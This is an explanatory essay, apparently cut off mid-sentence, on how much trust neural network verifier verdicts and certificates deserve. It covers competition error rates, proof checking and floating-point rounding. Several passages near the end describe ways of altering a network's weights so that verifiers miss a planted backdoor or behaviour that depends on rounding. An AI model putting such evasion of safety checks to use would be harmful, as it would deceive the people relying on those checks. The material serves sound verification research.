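# How much trust do formal verification certificates for neural networks deserve?

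## What does a neural network verifier prove, and what does it hand over?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network has a stated property for every input in some set. Testing can't prove such a property, because the set is usually infinite and a change to an image too small for a person to notice can change the label a network gives it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, count more than a dozen verifiers, and an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared them since 2020. People hope to use verifiers in areas like aircraft, cars and medical devices, where they want more than a good test score. But a verifier is a large and complicated program, and it normally gives its user only a one-word answer. The question is how much to trust that answer, and what could accompany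 it to justify more trust.

### The network and the claim about it

Once training ends, the numbers inside a network stop changing, so the network is a fixed function that turns one list of numbers (say, the brightness of each pixel) into another (say, a score for each possible label). Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes this function as a graph of small operations. Affine operations multiply their inputs by constants and add up the results. Activation functions sit between them. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU therefore has two phases, active (the input passes through) and inactive (the output is 0). If the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network does only linear arithmetic, which is easy to reason about. Most of the difficulty of verifying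 a ReLU network comes from not knowing the phases in advance.

The specification is the formal statement of the property. It defines a set of inputs and a condition the output must satisfy for all of them. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network steers an aircraft away from collisions by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. The specification covers every situation in which a slow intruder is at least 55,947 feet from a fast-moving aircraft, and it requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500. Nobody can write a specification for "recognises cats correctly", as Albarghouthi points out, so verifiers work on narrower properties like this one.

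The standard case is local robustness. Start from one image x* that the network labels as, say, a handwritten 7. The covered inputs are all images x within some distance ε of x*, for instance all those in which no pixel differs by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The output condition is that the label stays 7. In symbols:

for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, label(f(x)) = label(f(x*))

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) restates this more conveniently as the claim that the original label's score minus any other label's score is never negative in the region. Proving robustness then means finding tight enough lower bounds on these differences.

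In the competition, a verifier receives the network and the specification as two files, plus a time limit. The specification file describes a violation, and the verifier looks for an input that fits the description (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The jargon is confusing because "SAT" (satisfiable) means that a violating input exists, and "UNSAT" means that none does. In plainer words, the possible verdicts are "violated", "holds" and "unknown".

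### Bounds first, then cases

Take a network small enough to verify by hand. It has one input x, somewhere between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The claim is that y stays below 1.5. A person can see that this is true because y is the absolute value of x. A verifier has to prove it by calculating with the network's parts.

The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network in place of single numbers. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], and their sum y lies in [0, 2]. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but useless. For y to reach 2, both ReLUs would have to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. Albarghouthi calls interval bounds "non-relational", meaning that they keep a range for each value but lose how the values depend on one another. In his example,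 a network computes x + (−x), which is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval method gives the range −1 to 1.

Case splitting brings back some of the lost information:

- If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x, which is at most 1, and the second outputs 0. So y ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which is at most 1. So again y ≤ 1.

Final cases like these are called the leaves of the proof. Every x between −1 and 1 falls into at least one of them, and y is at most 1 in both, so the claim follows.

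The proof needs both leaves. Suppose the network were y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) instead. The leaf with x ≥ 0 is unchanged, but at x = −1 the output is 2, so the claim is false. If a bug made the verifier drop the other leaf, it would print "holds" even though its work on the first leaf contained no mistake.

The best-known verifiers use this same method, called "branch and bound". Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer find it in α,β-CROWN (the winner of VNN-COMP 2025), NeuralSAT, Marabou and several others, and build on this shared structure in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. The program computes bounds for the whole problem. If they are too loose, it splits the problem, either on a ReLU that could still be in either phase or by cutting the input region in two, and tries again on each part. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the process ends when every subproblem has passed or when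 one yields a counterexample, a covered input on which the network breaks the specification.

Modern verifiers also start from better bounds than plain intervals. They bound each unit by straight lines in the input, which preserves some of the relations between units. This works very well on the toy network. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(−x) never rises above −0.5x + 0.5 (Albarghouthi gives the general construction). Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any split. On larger networks these bounds are also too loose, so the verifier starts splitting.

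A verifier that splits on ReLU phases may not have to check every combination separately. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* gives an example with four ReLUs in which only four leaves cover all sixteen combinations, because the leaf where the fourth ReLU is inactive covers eight of them. But Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that the tree of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which is why verifiers put so much work into tightening bounds before they split.

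A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold, and complete if it reports "holds" for every property that does. Interval propagation alone is sound but incomplete. On the toy network, it gave no false answer but failed to prove a true claim. Someone deciding whether to believe a "holds" needs the verifier to be sound, and completeness is of little use without soundness. Szász and colleagues observe that a mere search for counterexamples counts as complete if it answers "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search never misses a true property, but it also approves any false one whose counterexamples it fails to find.

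### Why "violated" is easier to trust than "holds"

If the claim about the toy network is instead that y stays below 0.9, a verifier returns "violated" and the counterexample x = 1. Anyone can confirm that the claim is false just by running x = 1 through the network, which gives ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1. This check works even if the verifier is badly built or found x = 1 by luck.

The organisers of VNN-COMP generally don't know the right answer to a problem beforehand. When tools disagree, a "violated" answer counts as correct if and only if it comes with a valid counterexample. To check counterexamples in 2025, the organisers discarded the network outputs the tools reported and recomputed them from the inputs with a standard runtime. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Nobody could run a comparable test on a "holds" answer, which was marked incorrect only if a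 competing tool produced a valid counterexample. A wrong "holds" would therefore have earned 10 points if every tool missed the counterexample.

Complexity theory suggests that "holds" verdicts are inherently harder to back with evidence than violations. Verifying a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, so whenever a violation exists, there is short evidence of it that a computer can check quickly. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that equally short proofs for all the "holds" cases would establish that NP = coNP, which is a major open problem and may well be false. If it is false, some true "holds" verdicts have only very long proofs in any format. A verifier that soundly reaches "holds" has in effect gone through a proof, but it usually doesn't keep it. Duong and colleagues describe this in their slides as "unsat has no evidence!", where "unsat" means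 that no violation exists.

### What can come with a "holds"

Philosophers use the word "warrant" for what makes a belief justified, as distinct from what makes it true. Someone who decided by a coin toss that y stays below 1.5 would have a true belief but no warrant for it. Similarly, if nobody has good reason to think a verifier is sound, its verdicts may all be correct, but its users have no warrant for believing them. Warrant therefore depends on what the user has besides the verdict. There are roughly five possibilities, and we need to ask what each one justifies believing.

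At minimum, a verifier gives the user a verdict with no supporting proof. The only reason to believe the verdict is then trust in the verifier's code, and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* puts α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT at about 20,000 lines each. Verifiers of this kind have reported "holds" for properties with known counterexamples.

A result deserves more trust if other people can rerun the computation. VNN-COMP requires every team to supply scripts that install its tool and run it on a given problem, and the organisers publish the benchmarks and results. A rerun would expose a copying error in a results table or a fluke on one machine. It does little to expose a bug in the verifier, which will most likely produce the same wrong answer again. Running a different verifier on the same files is a better test, but the two verifiers may have parts in common. For example, the top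 two finishers in 2025 both have a branch-and-bound design and use the commercial solver Gurobi for some of their work.

The verifier may also write out a certificate, a record that a separate program can check step by step. (Many papers use "certified" for any robustness guarantee, with or without such a record.) For the toy network, the certificate would give the split at x = 0 and the arithmetic showing that y ≤ 1 on each side. For real networks, *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac et al.) describes a tree that replicates the verifier's case splits, with a short list of numbers at each leaf from which a checker can derive a contradiction. An unchecked certificate can be wrong for the same reasons as a bare verdict, but running the checker can reveal the mistake. According to the paper, if rounding errors led the verifier to a false "holds", the check will fail at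 one of the leaves and the user will get a warning.

Another kind of certificate is one that a separate program has checked and accepted. This is attractive because the checker can be much simpler than the verifier. The one by Duong and colleagues has about 800 lines. They tested it with two verifiers on a set of 400 problems, and it accepted 93.7% of the proofs generated by one and 99.4% of those generated by the other. For the rest, a user would have a certificate that the checker had not accepted. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach inside Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. It treats outside verifiers as "optional producers rather than trusted authorities" and checks their output against a definition of the network in Lean.

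Finally, someone might prove that the verifier is sound, which would cover all its verdicts at once. Isac and colleagues call this "typically infeasible" for tools as complex as current ones. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this by choosing a much simpler method. Their program computes, once per network, an upper limit on how fast the gap between any two output scores can change as the input moves. For each answer, it then checks whether the winning score leads every other score by more than that limit times ε. If so, no input within distance ε can overturn the result. They used the program verifier Dafny to prove this about the code itself. Published methods often come with a soundness theorem for the algorithm, but the program may not match the algorithm. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors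 in the earlier implementation that inspired theirs.

Several of these are "specified but not fully checked", meaning that every step of the derivation is settled but nobody has gone through them all. A rerunnable computation is one example, since the program, files and settings together determine what happens, or very nearly, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a varying order. An unchecked certificate is another, with the advantage that its steps are written out. A bare verdict usually isn't even specified, because it doesn't determine which version of the program ran or with what options.

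Less obviously, a checked certificate can belong here too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker with optional modes that accept some parts of a proof without checking them, to balance reliability against speed. The checker in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* goes through every leaf but passes each one to Gurobi, and the argument for the checker's correctness assumes that Gurobi is always correct. Its developers also ran an automated tool on the checker's code, but the tool explored possible paths through the program only to a certain depth. Of the five, only the soundness proof in Dafny is clearly both specified and fully checked. A machine has checked every step of it, but users must still trust Dafny itself and whatever turns the verified code into a running program.

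## How often do verifiers give wrong answers?

Most people who run a verifier get only a verdict, so how much they should trust it depends on how often such verdicts are wrong. The best public evidence comes from the VNN-COMP competition. In the main track in 2025, six tools that try to prove their answers returned about 6,400 "holds" verdicts. The organisers counted either 7 or 58 of these as errors, depending on how they treated rounding, which gives a recorded error rate of about 0.1% or 0.9%. The true rate could well be higher, because the organisers can only count errors that a competitor exposes.

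### What the competition counted

The main track had seven tools and 16 benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues. A benchmark is a set of related problems, such as one image classifier with 100 images to check. A benchmark entered the main track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it. The teams had to lock their tools' settings before the organisers published the final problems.

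Under the scoring rules, a correct answer earned 10 points, an error lost 150, and "unknown", a timeout or a crash earned nothing. This discourages guessing, but a tool that can't finish a proof can still gain points on average by printing "holds" anyway. If the chance of the answer being shown to be wrong is p, the average gain is 10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p points, which is positive when p is below 1/16, or about 6%.

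One of the seven tools, SobolBox, does something close to this quite openly. It spreads sample points over the input region, pushes the most extreme outputs further with a local optimiser, and answers "holds" if it sees no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They aren't proofs at all, which is why the figures above leave SobolBox out. (NNV, another of the tools, has a statistical method alongside its proof methods, and its team says that this method gives only probabilistic guarantees.)

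The organisers scored everything twice:

| Tool | "Holds" accepted, no tolerance | Errors, no tolerance | "Holds" accepted, tolerance 1e-6 | Errors, tolerance 1e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 5 | 1,370 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 55 | 740 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 0 | 1,072 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 2 | 908 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 0 | 728 | 19 |

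The error columns also include any "violated" verdict that came without the required counterexample.

The organisers scored the results twice because of a problem they had not met in earlier years. When they replayed counterexamples, they found that rounding could make the same input give different outputs on different hardware. An input that broke the specification on the tool's machine might narrowly fail to break it on theirs. One scoring counted a counterexample only if it broke the specification when replayed, while the other applied a tolerance that let it miss by up to one millionth.

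This small allowance raised total errors from 62 to 495. For every tool, errors rose by exactly as much as accepted "holds" verdicts fell, while the number of "violated" verdicts stayed the same. So all 433 extra errors are "holds" verdicts that passed under the strict rule but failed once a competitor's near miss counted as a counterexample. SobolBox gave 382 of them. Since a tool gives one verdict per problem, the official answer to at least 382 problems depended on the allowance of one millionth.

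Neither column gives the true number of wrong verdicts. The strict rule doesn't penalise a wrong "holds" if rounding on the organisers' machine hides the violation. The tolerant rule can penalise a correct "holds", because it can count an output as a violation even when it is within the limit by half a millionth. NNV and nnenum swap places in the ranking depending on the rule, and the organisers left open which one future competitions should use.

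Error counts from the year before are even harder to interpret. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list 403 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Marabou, 281 for NeuralSAT, 101 for CORA and 2 for nnenum. But they added a note that NeuralSAT and CORA had lost points for correct results in an unexpected file format. The counts for those two tools therefore overstate how often they gave wrong answers.

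### What a clean record shows

α,β-CROWN had 1,493 accepted "holds" verdicts in 2025 and no recorded error under either rule. Suppose that each of its "holds" verdicts has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, and that the competition would expose every wrong one. Then the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^1493

For p = 0.2%, this is about 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.2%, or one in 500. That would be a good error rate for most software, but it is rather weak for a result described as a proof.

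Even this bound assumes that the competition exposes every wrong verdict, which it doesn't. If it exposes only a fraction d of them, the chance of a clean record becomes (1 − dp)^1493, and the bound rises to 0.2% divided by d. With one error in ten exposed, the clean record is compatible with an error rate of 2%. If the competition can expose none, the record puts no upper limit on the rate.

Nobody knows d, but there is reason to think it's low. NNV, for example, searches for a counterexample before it attempts a proof. A tool like that catches easy violations in its search, so any violation it wrongly proves absent is hard to find, and competitors will have trouble finding it too.

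Some benchmarks also contain few violations. The designers of a benchmark of vision transformers (a type of image network) in the secondary track dropped nearly all the images for which an attack had found a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues include a warning that this version may not reveal soundness problems. The designers of the CIFAR-100 image benchmark also filtered their problems, but left in around 18% with counterexamples to catch unsound tools.

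A "holds" verdict can be wrong only if the property is false. On a benchmark where nearly every property is true, even a program that always printed "holds" would rarely be wrong. The same program would be wrong much more often on a badly trained network with many false properties. So an error rate from the competition doesn't apply to other problems unless they have a similar mix of true and false properties.

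The verdicts aren't independent either. One benchmark, safeNLP, has 1,080 problems, all about two small networks, each with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Bugs in a verifier tend to depend on something specific, like a type of layer, a form of specification or an option the user has switched on, so hundreds of correct verdicts on the same small network are closer to one repeated test than to hundreds of different tests.

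The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped to propose four of the 16 benchmarks in the main track, so it knew those kinds of problem well. This is normal for the competition, in which many benchmarks come from participants, but it makes the sample less like the problems of an outside user. The team earned its clean record with a separate competition version of its program, and it asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the results.

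None of this is evidence that α,β-CROWN is unreliable. It solved more problems than any other tool and had no recorded errors. That is some evidence of reliability, but not enough to support a figure like 0.2%.

### Tests with known answers

Two benchmarks in the 2025 competition had correct answers known in advance, so wrong answers on them could be identified without a competitor finding a counterexample.

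The α,β-CROWN team contributed SoundnessBench, in which every property is false, so a "holds" verdict probably indicates a bug. The designers planted counterexamples that are meant to be hard for standard attacks to find. Under the 2025 rules, however, a "holds" verdict counted as wrong only if a competitor found the planted counterexample. The organisers said they would explore using the known answers as ground truth in later competitions. α,β-CROWN has no recorded errors on SoundnessBench either, but that record is limited by the 2025 scoring rule and by the fact that its own team designed the test.

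The other benchmark, SAT ReLU, has 50 problems of each kind. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, started from logical formulas that he knew to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. He then built networks in which a violating input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A tool that always gives the same answer, whether "holds" or "violated", gets half of the problems wrong.

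A benchmark's known answers can be wrong if its construction is flawed. The network has to reject any input between 0 and 1, since such an input stands for neither false nor true. While adapting the method for another benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues noticed that the condition in an earlier published proof is satisfied by every number from 0 to 1. They replaced it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which within that range is true only at 0 and 1. Had they copied the published condition, some of their benchmark's known answers could have been wrong.

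A larger attempt is VeriStress-GT, by Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They built networks that are robust for a reason a person can follow but a verifier may find difficult. One of their constructions uses pairs of ReLUs. If x₀ is the original input, the two ReLUs in a pair receive

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀)

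where w is a list of constants and γ is a positive number. The two always add up to 2γ, so the larger one is always at least γ. The network takes the larger value from each pair and uses the smallest of these as the score of the correct label, while every other label scores 0. The correct label therefore wins on every possible input. But a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately has to consider a case in which both output 0, although no input produces it. This is the same loss of information that made the interval bound useless on the toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). PyRAT proved all 14 problems of this type within the ten-minute limit, and Marabou proved two.

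Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 problems from nine such constructions. The right answer was always "holds":

| Verifier | "Holds" (correct) | "Violated" (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

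Eight of the 773 definite verdicts (about 1%) were wrong. All eight were false alarms, which a user can catch by running the supposed counterexample through the network. The 225 problems can't be used to detect a wrong "holds" verdict, because the property is true in all of them.

Troxell and colleagues describe all 225 benchmark labels as analytically proven, which is too strong for 53 of them. For 31 of these problems, they used an optimisation solver to compute the exact distance r* at which the network's predicted label first changes, then asked the verifiers about a slightly smaller distance, in some cases 0.99999 times r*. They attribute many of the false alarms to numerical tolerances, and say that problems at 0.999 times r* led several verifiers to answer "violated". This close to r*, however, the benchmark label also depends on the solver's precision. For the other 22 problems, they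 searched from 50 random starting points for a place where the predicted label changes and kept the problem if they found none. SobolBox reaches its "holds" verdicts in much the same way.

The paper's most worrying result came from a separate test, in which Troxell and colleagues generated problems with distances larger than r*, where the property is false. A popular open-source verifier, which they left unnamed to keep the paper anonymous during review, answered "holds" on some of them. A classifier of handwritten digits can change its label to any of nine other digits, so a "holds" verdict is justified only if the verifier has excluded all nine. The error came from a routine that ran before the main search, which checked the nine digits one by one but returned only the result for the last. If an image of a 7 could be misclassified as a 3 but not as a 9, and the 9 was checked last, the program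 reported that the property held.

This is the same error as the dropped leaf in the toy example, but in a real program. The bug appeared only when the optional routine was on, an earlier alternative was possible and the last one was impossible. But the form of the specification was ordinary, since VNN-COMP requires robustness problems to list the other labels as alternatives in this way. The developers have since fixed the bug. The paper doesn't give an error rate, and estimating one would be hard because a program with such a bug is always right on one class of problems and can be repeatedly wrong on another.

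Error rates are much higher for general software verifiers, which check ordinary programs. Some people hope to use them on neural networks because they can reason about the rounding in the code that actually runs. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. The property being checked holds in 450 of the programs and fails in the other 462. For functions of one 32-bit number, the researchers established the correct answer by trying every possible input.

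On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools ran with the settings their developers had chosen for a software verification competition, so misuse is unlikely to explain these results.

An earlier version of the benchmark came out in 2023, and most of the tools improved dramatically on it within a year. Developers do fix errors once they see a problem with a known answer, but this mainly helps with the kinds of error that the problems cover.

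### When verifiers agree

A user who doubts one verifier can run another. Suppose that each of two verifiers wrongly answers "holds" on 1% of false properties. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.01%, and agreement between them is excellent evidence. In general, though, the probability that both are wrong is

P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

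If half of the first verifier's errors come from a component that the second one also uses, and that component fails in the same way for both, then both verifiers will be wrong together about 0.5% of the time. The second run therefore halves the first verifier's 1% error rate. If the two verifiers' errors were independent, it would reduce that rate by a factor of 100.

Shared components have caused errors. In 2024, Marabou gave unsound results on the vision transformer benchmark. It passed these problems to the solver Gurobi, and Brix and colleagues report that Gurobi could answer "infeasible", meaning that no violation exists, where counterexamples were expected. They credit the developers of α,β-CROWN, a rival tool, with discovering this. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also use Gurobi, and in 2025 nnenum could optionally use it. If two tools send similar problems to the same solver and it fails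 on both, their agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

The organisers also remarked in both years that the best performers seem to be converging on the same design, which combines linear bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound. Tools of this type can make the same mistake even if they share no code, for instance if they all ignore rounding. They also read the same network and specification files, so if a file doesn't express what its author meant, every tool will check the wrong problem. Some problems are also harder than others, which makes two tools more likely to fail on the same one.

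For these reasons, it matters how the competition settles disagreements between tools. According to its own report, a valid counterexample decides the result, whereas Troxell and colleagues state that the competition uses majority voting when tools disagree because of numerical tolerance. The counterexample rule is much better than a vote, since one genuine counterexample can override wrong results from six tools that share a flaw. But it can't help when every tool that answers returns "holds".

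Agreement between verifiers is stronger evidence when the tools have less in common. PyRAT, for example, tracks sets of possible values with a different geometric method, and its team says that it accounts for floating-point rounding. A "holds" result from both PyRAT and α,β-CROWN should therefore reassure a user more than one from both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. How much more is unknown, because nobody seems to have measured how often these tools fail together.

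NeuroCodeBench, a benchmark for software verifiers, takes some of its expected answers from other verifiers. Of its 450 programs whose property is supposed to hold, 125 come from VNN-COMP problems. Manino and colleagues replayed the counterexamples for problems with "violated" verdicts and dropped two whose counterexamples no longer worked in the C version. For the 125, they had no counterexamples to replay and write that they had "no option but to trust" the competition's verifiers. A software verifier that disagrees with one of these labels will be marked wrong, even if the label is wrong.

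## Can a correct proof be false of the network that actually runs?

A correct proof can be false of the network that actually runs, because most proofs about neural networks concern a function on the real numbers, in which every sum and product is exact. The network in a car or a phone usually computes with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after nearly every operation. According to Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. The resulting difference in output is usually tiny, but it can change the label of an input for which two labels are almost tied, and a proof has to cover any such inputs in its region.

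### What rounding does to a sum

Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but just above that the numbers it can represent are 2 apart. The number 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2^53. So in double precision

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

1 + (2^53 − 2^53) = 1

Both lines add the same three numbers, and both would give 1 in exact arithmetic. In single precision (the 32-bit format), the same error occurs at 2^24, where double precision still gives the right answer.

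A network layer consists mostly of long sums, and its mathematical definition doesn't specify the order of addition. A single processor core may add the terms from left to right, while a graphics processor splits the sum into parts and combines them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways the PyTorch library can compute the same type of layer and found that their rounding errors usually differed by the end of the first layer. According to Szász and colleagues, the order can also depend on memory size and on how many inputs the network processes at once, and it can change between runs on parallel hardware.

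Rounding can undermine a guarantee in two ways. First, a verifier that calculates in floating point may get slightly wrong bounds and accept a step that is false even for the exact network, meaning the network computed without rounding. Second, the proof may be correct for the exact network, but the deployed network may give a different label to some covered input because it rounds. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier or checker prevents only the first problem.

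### The early counterexamples

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to the solver Gurobi. They showed that completeness is a weakness here, because a complete verifier has to answer "holds" whenever the original label keeps a lead over the others within distance ε, even if that lead is far smaller than the network's rounding error. Such small leads occur between any input around which the network is robust and another that it labels differently. As you move gradually from the first input to the second, the smallest lead within distance ε changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but arbitrarily small.

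Jia and Rinard darkened test images to find inputs at the edge of what the verifier, MIPVerify, would accept. They used 32 images from each of two data sets and five implementations, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of these, the implementation gave a different label to an image inside the region that MIPVerify had declared safe. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. This isn't an error rate for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard deliberately chose these edge cases.

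Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images from one data set and for none of the darkened ones. The loose bounds happened to prevent false guarantees on the darkened images, but Jia and Rinard could make CROWN give a false guarantee by choosing the network's weights themselves.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) also chose the weights, building networks whose actual robustness was radically different from what a complete verifier computed. They showed how to add a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) to any network so that the verifier missed it completely. Szász and colleagues attribute this to the first fault, rounding inside the verifier's optimisation solver. In their tests, three verifiers that use such solvers or similar optimisation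 missed the backdoor, while those that rely on bound propagation, including β-CROWN, caught it. A very small random change to the weights stops this particular attack, but Zombori and colleagues conjectured that others exist.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied programs that report a "certified radius", a distance within which the label supposedly can't change. ("Certified" has its looser meaning here, with no record to check.) For a linear classifier, which labels x by the sign of w·x + b, the exact radius is

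R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

A computer rounds when it evaluates this formula, and if the computed radius is too large, an input with the other label can lie inside it. Jin and colleagues searched for such inputs by two standards. The lenient one measured distances in ordinary floating point, which can slightly underestimate them, and the strict one used an upper bound on the true distance.

| Source of the guarantee | Success of the search, lenient | Success, strict |
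|---|---|---|
| Exact formula, random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Exact formula, linear classifiers of digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, tiny network with one hidden unit | 2.6% | not tested |
| Optimisation solver, ordinary small network | 15.83% | not tested |
| Optimisation solver, network with weights forced to be positive | 60.76% | not tested |

Every figure would be zero if the guarantees were sound. On linear classifiers, most of the successes disappear under the strict standard, so they may come more from rounding the distance than from an error in the radius. For the networks, Jin and colleagues found an image that the network mislabelled, then asked the verifier whether the network was robust up to exactly that distance. They had approached the image in steps of 0.00001, so it lay barely past the point where the label changes. Verifiers evidently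 can't be trusted so close to that point, but a user who asks about a round number like 0.1 will rarely be that close unless someone has deliberately arranged it.

### Sound for the exact network, unsound for the deployed one

These attacks left open the possibility that a verifier could solve the problem by rounding carefully. Many verifiers that propagate intervals use a method called outward rounding. When they can't represent a bound exactly, they round a lower bound down and an upper bound up, so the true value always stays inside the interval.

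Szász and colleagues argue that even this isn't enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are right for the exact network, and practically sound if they cover every output the deployed network can produce, including those from different orders of addition. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) illustrates the difference with the numbers 2^53, 1 and 1, whose exact sum is 2^53 + 2. A verifier that starts with 1 + 1 never rounds, so its interval contains only 2^53 + 2. A deployed network that starts with 2^53 loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 2^53. The verifier's interval is correct for the exact sum but doesn't contain the network's output.

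Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding covers the network's result if the verifier adds in the same order as the network, with the same precision and rounding rule. They also prove that if the deployed network might use any order, then for some inputs and some order chosen by the verifier, the interval will miss a possible result. To prevent this, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers from large to small doesn't always find it, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. More advanced methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly have the same problem, because on a plain sum of constants they do the same calculation as interval arithmetic or a very similar one.

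Researchers altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its additions. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on the same graphics processor throughout, classified 0.11% correctly when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time. Testing the second network only in batches of ten would not have revealed the problem.

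Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations caught the easiest of the order-dependent networks, and four caught the next one. They attributed those four detections to luck. All ten missed both the hardest one and a network that misbehaved at a precision other than the verifier's own.

The result for the hardest network is weaker evidence than the others, because its bad behaviour didn't appear in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They reply that a practically sound verifier should still cover it, because it is very hard to list the orders of operations that a complex system might use. That's reasonable if "proved" has its normal meaning. But the experiments used only malicious networks. They show that a network's supplier can hide behaviour from a verifier, but they don't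 measure how often an honestly trained network breaks a guarantee.

### Counterexamples to a verified certifier

Murray's paper has evidence on both questions. It concerns the certifier that Tobler and colleagues proved sound in Dafny. That certifier approves an input x if the winning score leads every other score by more than Lε, where L is the certifier's upper bound on how fast that lead can change. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so the first fault can't arise. Tobler and colleagues noted that their guarantee assumes the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

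Rounding can break the guarantee even though L, a limit for the whole input space, is usually far too pessimistic and so leaves some slack. Murray searched for counterexamples and stopped after finding 30 for each of the three image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues had used. In single precision, they occurred at values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In float16, a 16-bit format, the values were thousands of times larger, between about 0.0004 and 0.009, and in double precision they were below a hundred-trillionth. Even the float16 distances are far below the ones people care about, which for these models are 0.141 to 0.3.

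Murray then looked for counterexamples to guarantees for unmodified test images at those standard distances, and found none in single precision. For these honestly trained networks, the exact-arithmetic guarantee seems good enough in practice, although the search could have missed something. Murray did find counterexamples after choosing the weights adversarially. The altered digit classifier was almost as accurate as before (98.33% against 98.40%), and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the standard distance that the running network labelled differently. The same happened for 204 and 370 images with the other two classifiers, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the approved images.

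The altered networks produce very large internal values that cancel out in exact arithmetic. In floating point, these values cause large rounding errors that don't cancel. The certifier analyzes the function the network would compute in exact arithmetic, which the alterations barely change, so it can't distinguish a network with tiny rounding errors from one with enormous ones.

### The condition that accounts for rounding

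Increasing L doesn't solve this problem. L limits how far the lead can change per unit of distance, so for two almost identical inputs it allows almost no change. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. Murray therefore keeps L for the exact network and adds separate bounds on the rounding error. The new check approves x if, for every other label,

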